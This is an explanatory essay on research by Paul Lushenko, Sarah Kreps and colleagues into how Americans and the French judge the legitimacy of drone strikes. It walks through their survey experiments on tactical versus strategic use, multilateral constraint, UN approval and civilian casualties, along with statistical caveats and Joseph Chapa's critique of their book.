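# Paul Lushenko and Sarah Kreps on how the public judges the legitimacy of drone strikes

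## What the researchers set out to explain

Paul Lushenko, Sarah Kreps and Shyam Raman study how the public judges strikes by armed drones, and above all what makes people accept a strike as legitimate. An armed drone has no pilot on board; its crew flies it from a control station that may be thousands of miles away and watches the target through cameras before firing. The United States carried out the first known killing of a terrorist leader by armed drone in Yemen in 2002, and drone strikes have been a main part of its counterterrorism policy ever since. France began its own strikes in 2019 in the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara. Before this work, Kreps ran experiments on whether poll wording inflates American support for drones. Lushenko has also written on how American presidents decide to use drones, and in 2024 he and Raman published a book, *The Legitimacy of Drone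 Warfare*.

The researchers wanted to explain why French drone strikes in Africa seemed to draw less criticism than American ones. Lushenko (2022), in *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, pointed out that both countries use the same type of aircraft there against the same kind of enemy, and that both have killed civilians. When he searched a news database, he found 60 per cent less coverage of French strikes than of American ones. The tone also differed, with some commentators writing that American strikes harmed Africans needlessly and others that French strikes were necessary for the region's security. Hanchett (2022), in *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare*, a Cornell University release about the team's work, gives two examples from 2021. A French drone killed Adnan al-Sahrawi, the leader of Islamic State in western Africa, and soon afterwards American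 drones killed two al-Qaeda leaders in Syria. France had sought United Nations backing beforehand, whereas the United States acted alone.

Press coverage is weak evidence of what the public thinks, though, and there are more ordinary explanations for a gap in it. The Dutch peace organisation PAX traced both drone programmes in *Remote Horizons* (2021). American drones had been striking Somalia since 2011, eight years before the first French strike, so reporters had an older and larger story to follow. In the Sahel, western journalists had to obey the French army's instructions unless they were willing to travel without protection, and there were hardly any independent observers to count the dead. PAX's account supports the view that the weapons and the harm were similar. Both countries flew Reapers, a large American-made model, and after a French operation in Burkina Faso in February 2020,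 the news site Mediapart collected testimony that a drone had killed several civilians. But France's first strike came during an operation with helicopters and ground troops, while the United States had relied on drones in Africa largely to avoid sending troops. Lushenko's explanation starts from such differences in how countries use drones.

### Legitimacy, support and legality

Perceived legitimacy is how appropriate or rightful people believe a strike to be. The researchers measure it by asking people to rate strikes, usually on a scale from 1 to 10. Their wording varies somewhat. The book's survey told respondents that legitimacy meant "how right or wrong" they perceived the strike to be, according to Joseph Chapa's 2025 review, which shares the book's title, *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare*. *US drone warfare faces questions of legitimacy, study of military chaplains shows* (Lushenko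 and Carter, 2024) uses the word for strikes "on sound moral and legal footing", which also includes legality.

Support, meaning whether people favour or approve of a strike, is a different attitude from perceived legitimacy, though the two usually go together. Somebody might think it rightful to kill a terrorist leader but oppose the strike because it could provoke retaliation, or back the strike for the safety it brings while suspecting that it was wrong. Most research on drones and public opinion had measured only support or approval. Lushenko (2023) pointed out this gap in *Drone Strike*, while discussing a book by the legal scholar Mitt Regan.

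The legality of a strike depends on whether it complies with the law of war, not on what the public thinks, though compliance may be hard to establish. Two of the law's rules matter throughout this research. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and aim only at combatants. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Writing for Good Authority, Kreps tied each rule to a common doubt about drones. Whether the people targeted are really terrorists is a matter of distinction, and how many bystanders die with them is a matter of proportionality.

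American policy was at times stricter than proportionality, which tolerates some foreseen civilian deaths if the target is important enough. Under the near certainty standard that President Obama announced in May 2013, at least on paper, the United States could strike outside areas of active hostilities only if it was nearly certain that the strike would kill or injure no civilians.

The researchers care about public beliefs for political reasons, since the law does not depend on them. People rarely contest policies they find legitimate, so officials are free to continue them. Lushenko and Kreps, in Brookings' *What makes a drone strike “legitimate” in the eyes of the public?* (2022), write that such acquiescence preserves officials' political capital. C4ISRNET's *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare* (2024), an admiring review of the book, similarly argues that public support or opposition can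 widen or narrow a government's military options. Officials behave as if they agreed. American military leaders called an August 2021 strike in Afghanistan "righteous," although it had killed ten civilians and missed the suspected terrorist.

All this is plausible, but research on drones offers little direct proof of it. Lushenko relies on studies of other military interventions. In *Drone Strike*, he concedes that scholars disagree about how much public attitudes affect drone policy, and that earlier work assumed an influence without demonstrating it. Drones may also be a poor case for the argument. They put no pilot at risk and need few troops on the ground, so a government can use them with very little public debate and therefore has less need for public approval.

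An older objection is that the definition is circular. If a strike is legitimate because people think it is, the word seems to explain nothing. Lushenko replies that the belief has consequences, because people do not dispute conduct they consider appropriate, and officials, knowing this, work to present their strikes as rightful. This is a good reason to measure the belief. Asking respondents directly about legitimacy also helps, because the researchers need not infer it from an absence of protest and then use it to explain that absence, which would be circular. But the ratings measure only what respondents believe, so they cannot show whether a strike is just, and respondents could rate an unjust strike 9 out of 10.

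### How a survey experiment works

An ordinary poll could not settle the puzzle about France and the United States. People who think better of French strikes may be reacting to the United Nations' role in them, to their feelings about France, or to something they once read. Poll questions also contain assumptions. Kreps gave the example of an NBC and *Wall Street Journal* poll that asked about using drones "to kill suspected members of Al Qaeda and other terrorists". This wording more or less presupposes that the government's description of the targets is accurate, and it does not mention bystanders or who authorised the strike.

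A survey experiment uses this sensitivity to wording. Researchers write several versions of an account that differ only in the feature they want to test, then randomly assign each participant one version to read. Suppose 200 people take part. Half, the control group, read that a country has killed a terrorist with a drone. The other half read the same account with an added sentence saying that the United Nations had approved the strike. The control group rates the strike at 5.4 on average, and the other group rates it at 6.2. Random assignment should give both groups about the same mix of ages, politics and prior opinions about drones, so the added sentence is the most likely cause of the 0.8-point difference.

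Chance could still have produced the gap. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is normal for a scale like this, two groups of 100 would differ by 0.8 or more about one time in forty even if the added sentence had no effect. Two groups of 25 would differ by that much about one time in four. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty.

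Lushenko often asks respondents about an invented "Country A" so that they do not simply fall back on what they already think of the United States. But the respondents then know only what they read in a paragraph, and they might react differently to a real strike with photographs and a named target.

### Use and constraint

Earlier writers on the ethics of drones tended to base legitimacy on a single moral norm. Some chose courage, arguing that soldiers ought to share the dangers of the battlefield and that killing from a safe distance falls short of that. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued nearly the reverse, that a military has a duty to use drones when they can spare its own soldiers. Others based legitimacy on the protection of civilians. In *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, Lushenko argues that none of these norms alone explains why people would judge two strikes differently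 when the place and the results are the same. He proposes that people judge quickly, by intuition, and draw on several norms at once, and that which norms come to mind depends on why a country uses drones and who limits its use of them.

The "why" of a drone strike is either tactical or strategic. Tactical strikes serve limited military aims on a recognised battlefield, such as defending ground troops. Commanders often order them in haste, during fighting that endangers their own soldiers. Strategic strikes are a main instrument of national policy, often used to kill terrorist leaders outside recognised battlefields in the hope that their organisation will collapse. Presidents or senior defence officials control these strikes, and the drones fly from a worldwide network of bases. Only the targeted side faces physical risk, and the campaign may erode the sovereignty of the country where the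 strikes take place.

Each kind of use therefore combines several features, which do not always occur together. For example, Lushenko and Carter treat killing an enemy leader as the typical strategic strike, but in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lushenko lists it among the aims of tactical strikes. Because the features are combined, an experiment's average ratings will not show whether respondents who prefer a tactical strike are responding to the battlefield, the soldiers at risk or the respect for borders.

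Constraint is either unilateral or multilateral. Under unilateral constraint, a country sets and enforces its own limits. The researchers' usual example is the near certainty standard. Under multilateral constraint, other countries or the United Nations help set or approve the limits. Allies might check the intelligence, confirm the target's location and insist on precautions for civilians. Lushenko calls this "participatory" accountability, a term for arrangements in which people affected by power can judge how it is used. The term fits loosely here, since allied governments and UN diplomats are not the people living under the drones. The distinction concerns who sets the limits, not how strict they are. Lushenko associates outside approval with stricter targeting rules, but he acknowledges in *Drone Strike* that shared oversight will not necessarily protect civilians.

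Crossing use with constraint gives four patterns, which Lushenko and Kreps named in their Brookings commentary:

| | Unilateral constraint | Multilateral constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic use** | Over-the-horizon strikes (United States in Pakistan) | Aerial occupation (United States in Libya) |
| **Tactical use** | Predatory strikes (civil war in Ethiopia, border dispute in Kashmir) | Juridical strikes (France in Mali) |

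Over-the-horizon strikes are so named because the country attacks terrorists from a distance, without putting troops on the ground. "Aerial occupation" refers to the lasting presence of drones above another country, which the authors think can undermine its sovereignty even when other states have approved. Libya in 2011 fits this pattern best. American Predators joined the NATO-led intervention there under a Security Council resolution, and PAX records that American drones kept operating in the country after the intervention ended.

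Predatory strikes are the most varied group. Lushenko later added the wars in Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh to the examples, so the label covers both governments bombing rebels at home and states at war with each other. He believes most countries now use drones this way, and that the strikes escape scrutiny because those inside a country's own borders raise fewer questions about sovereignty.

Juridical strikes are limited in aim and have international approval, an approach some scholars call a "French model". How much approval France sought is less clear than the name suggests. Hanchett writes that France submits its strikes to the United Nations, while *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* describes consultation with a peacekeeping mission that the United Nations authorised in 2013. Authorising a mission is a much looser form of approval than consenting to each strike. PAX found in 2021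 that France had no clear policy on how and when it would use armed drones.

According to the theory, French strikes seem more legitimate because they are tactical and multilateral, while the typical American strike is strategic and unilateral. Of the four combinations of use and constraint, Lushenko expected the public to rate the French one highest. He also expected tactical strikes under unilateral constraint to confuse people, because they seldom see such strikes in the news. France and the United States differ in both use and constraint, so comparing the two countries could not show which mattered. The experiments therefore had to vary them separately.

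## Experiments on legality, moral judgement and United Nations approval

Kreps had complained that poll questions left out the controversial parts of the American drone programme, and in 2014 she published an experiment that included them. She asked Americans whether they supported drone strikes, but some versions of the question raised doubts about the strikes' conduct or legal basis. The doubts about conduct concerned distinction or proportionality, and those about legal basis concerned authorisation under domestic or international law. With a neutral option for each, there were nine versions. As Kreps reported for Good Authority, 52 per cent of the control group supported the strikes. Support fell to 29 per cent when the question cast doubt on distinction and to 27 per cent when it cast doubt on proportionality. Doubts about authorisation also lowered support, but not by a statistically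 significant amount.

The causes of the two large drops in support are hard to separate. According to Just Security's *Social Science Data on Public Reactions to Drone Strikes and Civilian Casualties*, the distinction version suggested that the US government might define "terrorists" too broadly, while the proportionality version said that strikes had "often caused a number of civilian casualties". Both added that there might be "more civilian deaths than are actually reported", so some people in both groups may have reacted to the suggestion of a cover-up more than to either rule of war. Lushenko takes the study to show that Americans' support for strikes depends on how legal they seem, but that is too broad, since only the doubts about civilians made a significant difference.

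Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, adapted Kreps's wording for 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany but left out the hint of a cover-up. Participants read a mock news article in which their own government planned to attack al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. A sentence saying that drone strikes had often caused civilian casualties lowered support by more than one point on a seven-point scale, while people preferred drones to paratroopers by only 0.23 points. The scale and scenario differ too much from Kreps's to compare the sizes of the effects, but the result shows that civilian harm lowers support even when nobody suggests that a government is hiding it.

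Drones' reputation for precision may make the reaction stronger. Just Security also describes an experiment by the political scientist James Igoe Walsh. Some respondents read that an attack would use precise weapons, and others read that it would not. Those who expected precision felt more regret and less satisfaction when civilians died, although the outcome was the same in both groups. The effect was weaker when the precise weapons came from manned aircraft.

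### Legal criticism and criticism of effectiveness

Kreps and the political scientist Geoffrey Wallace checked the 2014 result by re-weighting the answers to match national figures for party affiliation. They wrote in Just Security that this made them more confident in the result, but they also ran a follow-up with a representative sample. In *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes*, Kreps and Wallace (2016) examined whether legal criticism changes opinion more than criticism that drones do not work.

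About 2,000 American adults took part in the experiment in September 2013. A baseline group gave their opinions without reading any argument. Everyone else read an argument from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior military officers), the United Nations or Human Rights Watch. It concerned the military effectiveness of drone strikes, the sovereignty of the countries where they take place, or the protection of civilians. To match the real debate, the Joint Chiefs always defended the strikes and the other two always criticised them.

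Kreps and Wallace summarised the results in *International law and US public support for drone strikes*, published by OpenGlobalRights. Criticism based on sovereignty or civilian protection lowered approval by 6 to 8 per cent, and criticism of effectiveness lowered it by about half as much. The Joint Chiefs' arguments had little effect, but they only defended a policy that most respondents already supported, so this may not reflect distrust of generals.

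The gap between the two kinds of criticism is only three or four points. If the ten groups were of equal size, a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. The evidence is therefore stronger that legal criticism changes minds than that it changes more minds than other criticism does. The drop was also much smaller than the 23 to 25 points in Kreps's first experiment. She had written the doubts into the question, whereas here they came from named critics, whom respondents could disbelieve.

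It is also unclear how much of this has to do with law. A critique in openDemocracy questioned why Americans would care about international law at all, and whether they would still back drones if they compared them with the alternatives. People can object to killing bystanders without having heard of proportionality. In *Attitudes Toward the Use of Force*, Dill and Schubiger (2021) found in an experiment with 3,000 Americans that people prefer attacks on combatants to attacks on noncombatants, in line with the rule of distinction. But these preferences might agree with the law for purely moral reasons. The effect of the sovereignty argument is better evidence that legal principles matter, since that argument didn't rely on civilian deaths.

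### The 2021 experiment on use and constraint

These studies all measured support, whereas Lushenko's survey of March 2021 measured perceived legitimacy. The survey, which he published in *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, was the first test of his theory about use and constraint. He recruited 555 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of 548. They were somewhat younger and better educated than the US population, and mostly white.

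Each respondent read about a strike by Country A on a terrorist in Country B. In the strategic versions, Country A treated drones "as a key pillar of its national security policy and military strategy". It had the most drones in the world, kept them at bases across the globe and preferred drone strikes to raids. In the tactical versions, it saw drones only as "a tactic against terrorists on the battlefield", had few of them, did not send them to bases around the world and preferred raids.

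Under multilateral constraint, Country A's allies checked and approved its strikes, and could enforce precautions such as striking only when the target was alone. Under unilateral constraint, Country A acted "without consulting with or seeking the approval of other countries", and its own political leaders validated the targets. The control group read only that Country A uses drones to kill terrorists abroad.

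In every version, the strike killed a terrorist who had been planning to attack Country A, and it caused one civilian casualty. Respondents therefore had no reason to doubt that the target was a terrorist, unlike those in Kreps's distinction group. Lushenko chose one casualty because records of American strikes from 2002 to 2018 put the average between 0.53 and 1.15 per strike. Because the number of civilian casualties never varied, the experiment could not show whether constraint matters when only the target is hurt.

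Respondents rated the strike's moral legitimacy from 1 to 10, and the average across the four experimental groups was 6.2. Tactical strikes under multilateral constraint scored highest, nearly one point above strikes under unilateral constraint. Strategic strikes under multilateral constraint scored nearly three-quarters of a point less than tactical ones. The table shows how each group compared with the control group after Lushenko adjusted for sex, education, politics and two attitudes to world affairs. A confidence interval is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, so a difference is not statistically significant if its interval includes zero.

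| Version | Respondents | Difference from control group (points) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic, multilateral | 107 | +0.27 | −0.33 to 0.87 |
| Tactical, multilateral | 92 | +1.11 | 0.49 to 1.74 |
| Strategic, unilateral | 120 | −0.11 | −0.70 to 0.47 |
| Tactical, unilateral | 102 | +0.13 | −0.47 to 0.74 |

Lushenko's main prediction held. He also argues that use and constraint work in combination rather than separately, but the evidence for this is thinner. Based on the figures in the table, multilateral constraint added about 0.7 points on average and tactical use about 0.5. If the two worked separately, multilateral constraint should have helped both kinds of strike equally, but it added about 0.4 points to strategic strikes and about 1.0 to tactical ones. With groups this small, however, chance would produce a gap of that size nearly one time in five,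 and two separate effects would explain the ratings almost as well.

The wording also allows other explanations. Just before describing the strike, Lushenko reminded respondents of Country A's "high use" or "little use" of drone warfare. Respondents may have favored a country for using drones rarely, whatever it used them for. The multilateral versions also listed specific precautions to protect civilians, while the unilateral ones mentioned only a process for validating targets. Respondents might have rated a country acting alone just as highly if it had taken the same precautions. The strategic versions also made Country A easy to identify as the United States, because they said it had the most drones in the world and bases across the globe.

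Lushenko later wrote for the Modern War Institute that unilateral constraint causes Americans to question the legitimacy of strikes. This conflicts with the table, in which neither unilateral group rated the strike significantly lower than the control group did. In the original article, he also notes that respondents did not penalise strategic, unilateral strikes as one might have expected. Acting with allies did improve Country A's ratings, at least when it used drones tactically.

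### Blame, confusion and moral reasons

Lushenko also asked how morally responsible Country A was for the civilian casualty, again on a scale from 1 to 10. Unilateral constraint raised the rating by nearly half a point, though the statistical evidence for this effect was weaker than for the effect on legitimacy. Respondents blamed Country A significantly more than the control group did when the strike was strategic and unilateral, but did not differ significantly from the control group when it was tactical and multilateral. In his Modern War Institute article, Lushenko concludes that a country that conducts tactical, multilateral strikes can "altogether escape moral culpability" in the public's eyes.

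The lack of a significant difference from the control group does not show that people absolved Country A of responsibility for the tactical, multilateral strike. The control group had also read about a strike that harmed a civilian, and nothing in their version excused Country A. If they rated its responsibility at 7, for example, a similar rating for the tactical, multilateral strike would mean that people blamed Country A about as much for that strike. If people had absolved it, their ratings would be close to 1. A non-significant difference also does not show that the two groups agreed. With 92 people in one group and 127 in the other, and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the experiment would miss a real difference of half a point about two times in three.

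Lushenko had predicted that tactical strikes under unilateral constraint would confuse people, and he thinks they did. His evidence is that this group's legitimacy ratings did not differ significantly from the control group's, and that its members took about two minutes longer to finish a survey he expected to last ten. The ratings are weak evidence of confusion, because neither strategic group differed significantly from the control group either, and he does not call those respondents confused. All three groups may have found the strike about as legitimate as the control group did. Lushenko also warns against reading too much into this result.

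The completion times are more suggestive. Random assignment should have made the groups alike, and the version in question was slightly shorter than the tactical, multilateral one, so the extra time did not come from extra reading. But a few interruptions can distort an average. In a group of 102, one person who left the survey open for an extra three hours and twenty minutes would raise the average by two minutes. Median times, which such cases barely affect, would be better evidence. Slow respondents may also have been thinking hard. One member of this group seems to have understood the dilemma well, writing that the strike was an assassination that might have hit the wrong person, but that trying to bring the terrorist to court could also cost lives, and calling it "a double-edged sword".

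Writing for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko applies the finding to governments that bomb rebels at home, saying that Americans get confused when countries carry out strikes inside their own borders. But in every version of the experiment Country A struck Country B, so no respondent judged a domestic strike.

To find out which moral norms people had in mind, Lushenko asked them to explain their ratings in their own words. He sorted each answer into one of four categories: soldiers' courage, soldiers' safety, the protection of civilians, or a mixture. On average, only about eight people per group mentioned courage, which suggests that the old complaint about killing from a safe distance matters far more to philosophers than to the public. Soldiers' safety was the most common answer for strategic strikes with allied approval. The protection of civilians was most common for strategic strikes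 without allied approval and for tactical strikes with it, while mixed answers were most common for tactical strikes without it.

Lushenko concludes that people combine norms, and that how a strike is used and constrained determines which ones. But only the mixed answers directly show anyone combining them. The differences between groups could otherwise arise from different people each naming a single norm. His explanations of the pattern are also hard to reconcile. He suggests that allied oversight of strategic strikes reassured people about civilians, which left them free to think about soldiers. But people emphasised civilians when judging tactical strikes, which had the same oversight, and he attributes this to the risk of mistakes in the heat of battle. He had not predicted which norms people would mention for each kind of strike, so almost any pattern would have fitted the theory. And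 if moral judgements are quick intuitions, as he argues, people may not know what produced their own ratings.

The strongest predictor of the ratings was respondents' general attitude to military force, which Lushenko measured but did not vary. He asked whether military force "has a role to play in international affairs", on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Each step towards agreement went with a legitimacy rating 1.15 points higher, about as much as the advantage of tactical, multilateral strikes over the control group. Among people who did not favour force abroad, tactical strikes received the highest legitimacy ratings under either type of constraint. But Lushenko asked about military force after respondents had read about the strike and rated it, so the account may have influenced their answers, or they may have wanted to sound consistent.

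Other personal characteristics mattered less. Women rated strikes 0.34 points higher than men, and ratings rose 0.09 points with each step up in education. Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the print version of *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* also counts results significant at the 10% level, which it labels "low" statistical significance. More conservative respondents gave higher ratings in every experimental group except the one that read about tactical, unilateral strikes.

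### United Nations approval

In his Modern War Institute summary of the 2021 experiment, Lushenko writes that international approval makes strikes more legitimate, "especially from the United Nations". But his respondents had read only about allies, not the United Nations. He, Raman and Kreps tested United Nations approval in a separate study, *Multilateralism and Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2022). They surveyed about 1,800 people in France and the United States, and varied whether a strike had approval and which country carried it out.

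Lushenko and Kreps wrote for Brookings that United Nations approval raised both support for strikes and their perceived legitimacy in both countries. Hanchett reports that the results were statistically significant, and that people also viewed a strike more favourably if they believed it complied with international law. A statistically significant effect can still be small. For example, if half of 1,800 people read that the United Nations had approved a strike, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a difference of about a quarter of a point would be significant.

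This result does not fit well with Kreps's first experiment, in which doubts about legal authorisation made no significant difference. This may be because Kreps asked about the real American programme, on which many people already had an opinion. People may also be swayed more by hearing that a respected body has approved a strike than by hearing that lawyers disagree about it. The result is more consistent with the follow-up by Kreps and Wallace, in which criticism from the United Nations lowered approval of drones.

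People may value the two kinds of multilateral constraint for different reasons. In the 2021 experiment, allies checked the intelligence and enforced precautions for civilians. United Nations approval mainly gives permission to strike, though respondents may infer from it that the evidence is sound or that civilians will be safer. Both raised perceived legitimacy, which gives some support to Lushenko's general claim about outside involvement. However, this does not show whether people care about the permission itself or the protection they expect to come with it.

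Nationality also mattered. According to Hanchett, French respondents considered any unilateral strike less legitimate, whether France or another country carried it out. Americans found unilateral strikes by the United States more legitimate and more worthy of support. Lushenko adds that people in both countries favour their own side's strikes, Americans more so. He connects this with ethnocentrism, the habit of dividing people into one's own group and outsiders, which was also stronger among the Americans. If so, it may have affected the 2021 experiment too. Americans who recognised their own country in the strategic versions of Country A may have rated those strikes more generously, and the real preference for tactical strikes would then be larger than Lushenko measured.

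## The book's experiment in the United States and France, and its critics

The 2021 experiment left open whether constraint matters when a strike harms only its target. Lushenko and his colleagues addressed this question with a larger survey experiment, which became the centre of *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare*. Besides use and constraint, they varied whether a civilian died. They also surveyed the French, because most earlier research had covered only Americans. Lushenko and Kreps first described the results for Brookings in May 2022, two years before the book came out.

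The researchers surveyed 914 Americans and 909 French people, who read about a drone strike by a fictional "Country X" on a terrorist in "Country Y". The eight versions varied whether the strike was tactical or strategic, whether the constraint was unilateral or multilateral, and whether the strike killed one civilian or none. A control group read only that Country X "uses drone warfare to kill terrorists abroad" and had carried out a strike on one. Everyone then rated the strike's legitimacy from 1 to 10. Each of the nine groups had about 100 people per country.

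In his review, Chapa quotes some of the experiment's wording. In the strategic versions, Country X's leaders often ordered "targeted killing" by drone to serve national goals, "even if doing so erodes the sovereignty of other states". All eight versions described the target simply as "a terrorist".

### What Americans and the French preferred

Americans rated strategic strikes as most legitimate. If a civilian died, they considered the strike more legitimate under multilateral than unilateral constraint, but their ratings were similar under both if no civilian died. French respondents gave their highest ratings to tactical strikes under multilateral constraint, whether or not a civilian died. A civilian death could still have lowered all their ratings without changing the order.

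Each public therefore favoured roughly what its own government does, even though Country X was fictional. Chapa, who criticises most of the book, considers this difference between the two publics the book's strongest contribution. He thinks the French and Americans may disagree about the role of other countries in military operations generally.

The Brookings commentary ranks the types of strike but gives no average ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the American sample was large enough to detect a difference of about a third of a point between all the strategic and all the tactical versions. The finding about civilian deaths is harder to establish because it compares two effects. Suppose multilateral constraint raised Americans' ratings by 0.6 points when a civilian died and by 0.3 points when only the terrorist did. Only the 0.6 would be statistically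 significant, but chance alone would produce a gap that large between the two effects about two times in five. Americans may therefore have a modest preference for multilateral constraint even in strikes without a civilian death, despite the "similar ratings."

### The preference for one's own country

In their Brookings commentary, Lushenko and Kreps also reported that people favour their own country's strikes. The nine-scenario experiment could not have tested this directly, because Country X carried out every strike. The finding more likely came from the 2022 study of United Nations approval, which varied whether France or the United States was responsible. Lushenko later attributed it to the two studies together.

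Even the 2022 study supports the claim better for Americans than for the French, since Hanchett does not say the French were lenient towards France's own unilateral strikes.

The nine-scenario experiment might offer indirect evidence if respondents guessed which country they were reading about. Lushenko asked about this in 2021, at the end of the survey in *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*. Respondents rated how closely Country A resembled a real country, and those who saw a resemblance named it. A similar question about Country X would let researchers compare people who recognised their own country with people who did not. But recognition would not be randomly assigned, so the two groups might differ in other ways, such as how closely they follow the news.

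Lushenko and Kreps also report that Americans' preferred type of strike was "73% likely to be associated with a feeling of national superiority", the highest American figure for any type. The French figure was 42 per cent, the lowest for any type in France. They do not explain how they calculated these percentages. The contrast suggests that national pride has more to do with American preferences than with French ones, but it does not show that either public rated its own country's strikes higher.

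### The beliefs behind the ratings

To find out why people preferred some strikes, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect comes from a change in a given belief. If French respondents rated one version a full point higher than another, for example, the analyst would first estimate how much reading the higher-rated version changes a belief, such as agreement that military force has a role in the world. The analyst would then estimate how strongly that belief is associated with legitimacy ratings among people who read the same version. If the version raises agreement by 0.4 points, and each point of agreement is associated with a rating 0.5 points higher, then 0.2 points of the effect, or 20 per cent, comes from the change in belief.

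Lushenko and Kreps attributed about 20 per cent of the French preference to people's belief in the usefulness of armed force in world politics. Seeing global security as the job of the great powers accounted for 7.5 per cent, and concern about civilian casualties for slightly less. Even if these shares can be added, they come to about 35 per cent, so most of the preference remains unexplained. Lushenko's 2023 article cites the Brookings commentary but lists the French beliefs differently, replacing the responsibility of great powers with approval by the United Nations.

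Americans mostly emphasised international law. This surprised Lushenko and Kreps, since American strikes almost by definition breach another country's sovereignty. They suggest that Americans may see drones as a way to uphold the law. A simpler possibility is that people who already approve of a strike assume it was lawful, in which case their approval would explain the belief rather than result from it.

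The researchers also tested whether emotions explained the ratings, with mixed results. Lushenko notes that Kerstin Fisk, Jennifer Merolla and Jennifer Ramos had used the same method in France, Turkey and the United States, and had found that anger affected attitudes to strikes but found no effect of fear.

All these percentages assume that nothing else influences both respondents' beliefs and their ratings. Random assignment does not guarantee this, because the researchers assigned the versions but respondents brought their own beliefs. Somebody who admires the army may both believe in military force and rate strikes highly, and the analysis would then attribute to the belief an effect that comes from the admiration. A paragraph about Country X is also unlikely to do much to change a person's general view of military force. If it did not change that view, it could not have affected the ratings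 through it, however well the view predicted them.

### The conflict with the 2021 experiment

In 2021, Americans had given their highest ratings to tactical strikes under multilateral constraint. Now they preferred strategic ones. The two surveys differed in several ways:

| | March 2021 survey | The book's survey |
|---|---|---|
| **American respondents** | 548, from Amazon Mechanical Turk | 914 |
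| **Strategic use** | Drones are a "key pillar" of national policy; the country has the most drones in the world and bases across the globe | Leaders frequently order targeted killings for national objectives, even if this erodes sovereignty |
| **Target** | A terrorist who had been planning an attack on Country A | "A terrorist" |
| **Civilian casualties** | One in every version | One or none |
| **Americans' highest rating** | Tactical, multilateral | Strategic |

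The two experiments' results conflict only about use. Every strike in the 2021 experiment harmed a civilian, so the fair comparison is with the half of the book's versions in which a civilian died. In those, Americans preferred multilateral constraint, as they had in 2021.

Chance does not explain that disagreement very well. Tactical use raised the ratings by about half a point in 2021, and a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce an advantage that large only about one time in sixty.

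The 2021 respondents were younger and better educated than Americans in general, so the sample may have affected the results. But having more supporters of military force in a later sample would not have made strategic strikes the highest rated. Attitudes to force predicted ratings better than anything else in 2021, but support for force raised the ratings of tactical, multilateral strikes most, and people who did not support it also preferred tactical strikes.

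The wording is a more promising explanation. The 2021 strategic versions emphasised how many drones the country had and where it kept them, while the later ones emphasised the strikes' purpose. Americans may dislike a country keeping drones all over the world and still approve of a killing that serves national objectives.

The description of the target may have added to this. In 2021, all respondents knew that the terrorist had been planning an attack, so the purpose of every strike was clear. In the book's experiment, respondents had to guess the purpose, and those who read about "targeted killing" for national objectives may have imagined a more important target than those who read about a battlefield strike. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with the terrorist's rank and plans stated in every version. If Americans then preferred tactical strikes again, the missing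 information would probably explain the conflict between the two results.

### Whether Americans prefer unilateral constraint

The researchers have also described the American result in different ways. According to the Brookings commentary, Americans had no preference between unilateral and multilateral constraint unless a civilian died. A year later, Lushenko cited that commentary as evidence that Americans consider strategic strikes with unilateral constraint the most legitimate. He reasoned that if civilian casualties make Americans prefer multilateral constraint, they must "otherwise prefer unilateral constraint". This does not follow, because they might otherwise have no preference. Lushenko and Carter repeated the stronger claim in 2024, adding that civilian casualties lead Americans to reconsider.

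Both descriptions could be true of the same data. The strategic, unilateral strike that killed no civilians may have scored highest of the eight versions. If its multilateral counterpart scored almost as high, the ranking would be accurate but would not show that Americans prefer their country to act alone.

In his summary of the 2021 experiment, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, published by the Modern War Institute, Lushenko wrote that Americans "discount the legitimacy of over-the-horizon counterterrorism strikes". He and Carter later wrote that Americans see this type of strike as the most legitimate. Each article presents the result of one experiment as what Americans think and leaves out the experiment with the conflicting result.

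The difference matters in practice because a government has to seek approval before it knows whether a strike will kill a civilian. If Americans are indifferent between international approval and unilateral constraint when no civilian is harmed, seeking approval helps preserve a strike's legitimacy if a civilian dies and does not reduce it otherwise. If they prefer unilateral constraint when no civilian is harmed, approval still helps after a civilian death but makes other strikes look slightly less legitimate. Lushenko and Kreps advised the Biden administration to seek international approval in addition to its secret negotiations with the countries where it strikes. That advice fits the Brookings version of the result better than the later one.

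They also urged President Macron to adopt the near certainty standard, citing a United Nations finding that a French strike in Mali in January 2021 killed 19 civilians. The multilateral constraint that French respondents may value evidently does not prevent such mistakes.

### Reviews and Chapa's objections

The book's early reception was warm. Christopher Hunter, a former Justice Department and FBI official, called it "invaluable" in an April 2024 review for C4ISRNET, but he did not discuss how the survey worked. He expects opinions about single strikes to apply to drone swarms, which the experiment did not test. Political scientist Daniel Brunstetter praised the book's "elegant theory" in an endorsement for the publisher, though publishers choose endorsements to sell books.

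Chapa's March 2025 review is much more critical. He is a US Air Force officer and pilot with a doctorate in philosophy, and he admits that he has no training in social science. In his view, the survey fails two standard requirements, that respondents all understand the questions in the same way and that they have the information they need to answer. Lushenko and Raman do not appear to have replied in print.

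The survey defined legitimacy as how right or wrong a strike seems. Chapa objects that this definition confuses two kinds of judgement. He argues that legitimacy belongs to systems and institutions, whereas right and wrong apply to particular acts. Someone might accept a country's right to use drones and still think that one strike was wrong. The survey described both Country X's general practices and a single strike, so Chapa suspects that many people rated the practices.

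Confining legitimacy to systems seems too strict, since people also speak of legitimate targets and legitimate acts of self-defence. The definition cannot explain why the groups gave different ratings, because every group read the same one. It also cannot explain the conflict with the 2021 results, because Lushenko told respondents then too that legitimacy "relates to right or wrong behavior". But because respondents read this definition, the results concern moral judgements of strikes and are weak evidence of whether people accept a government's authority to conduct them.

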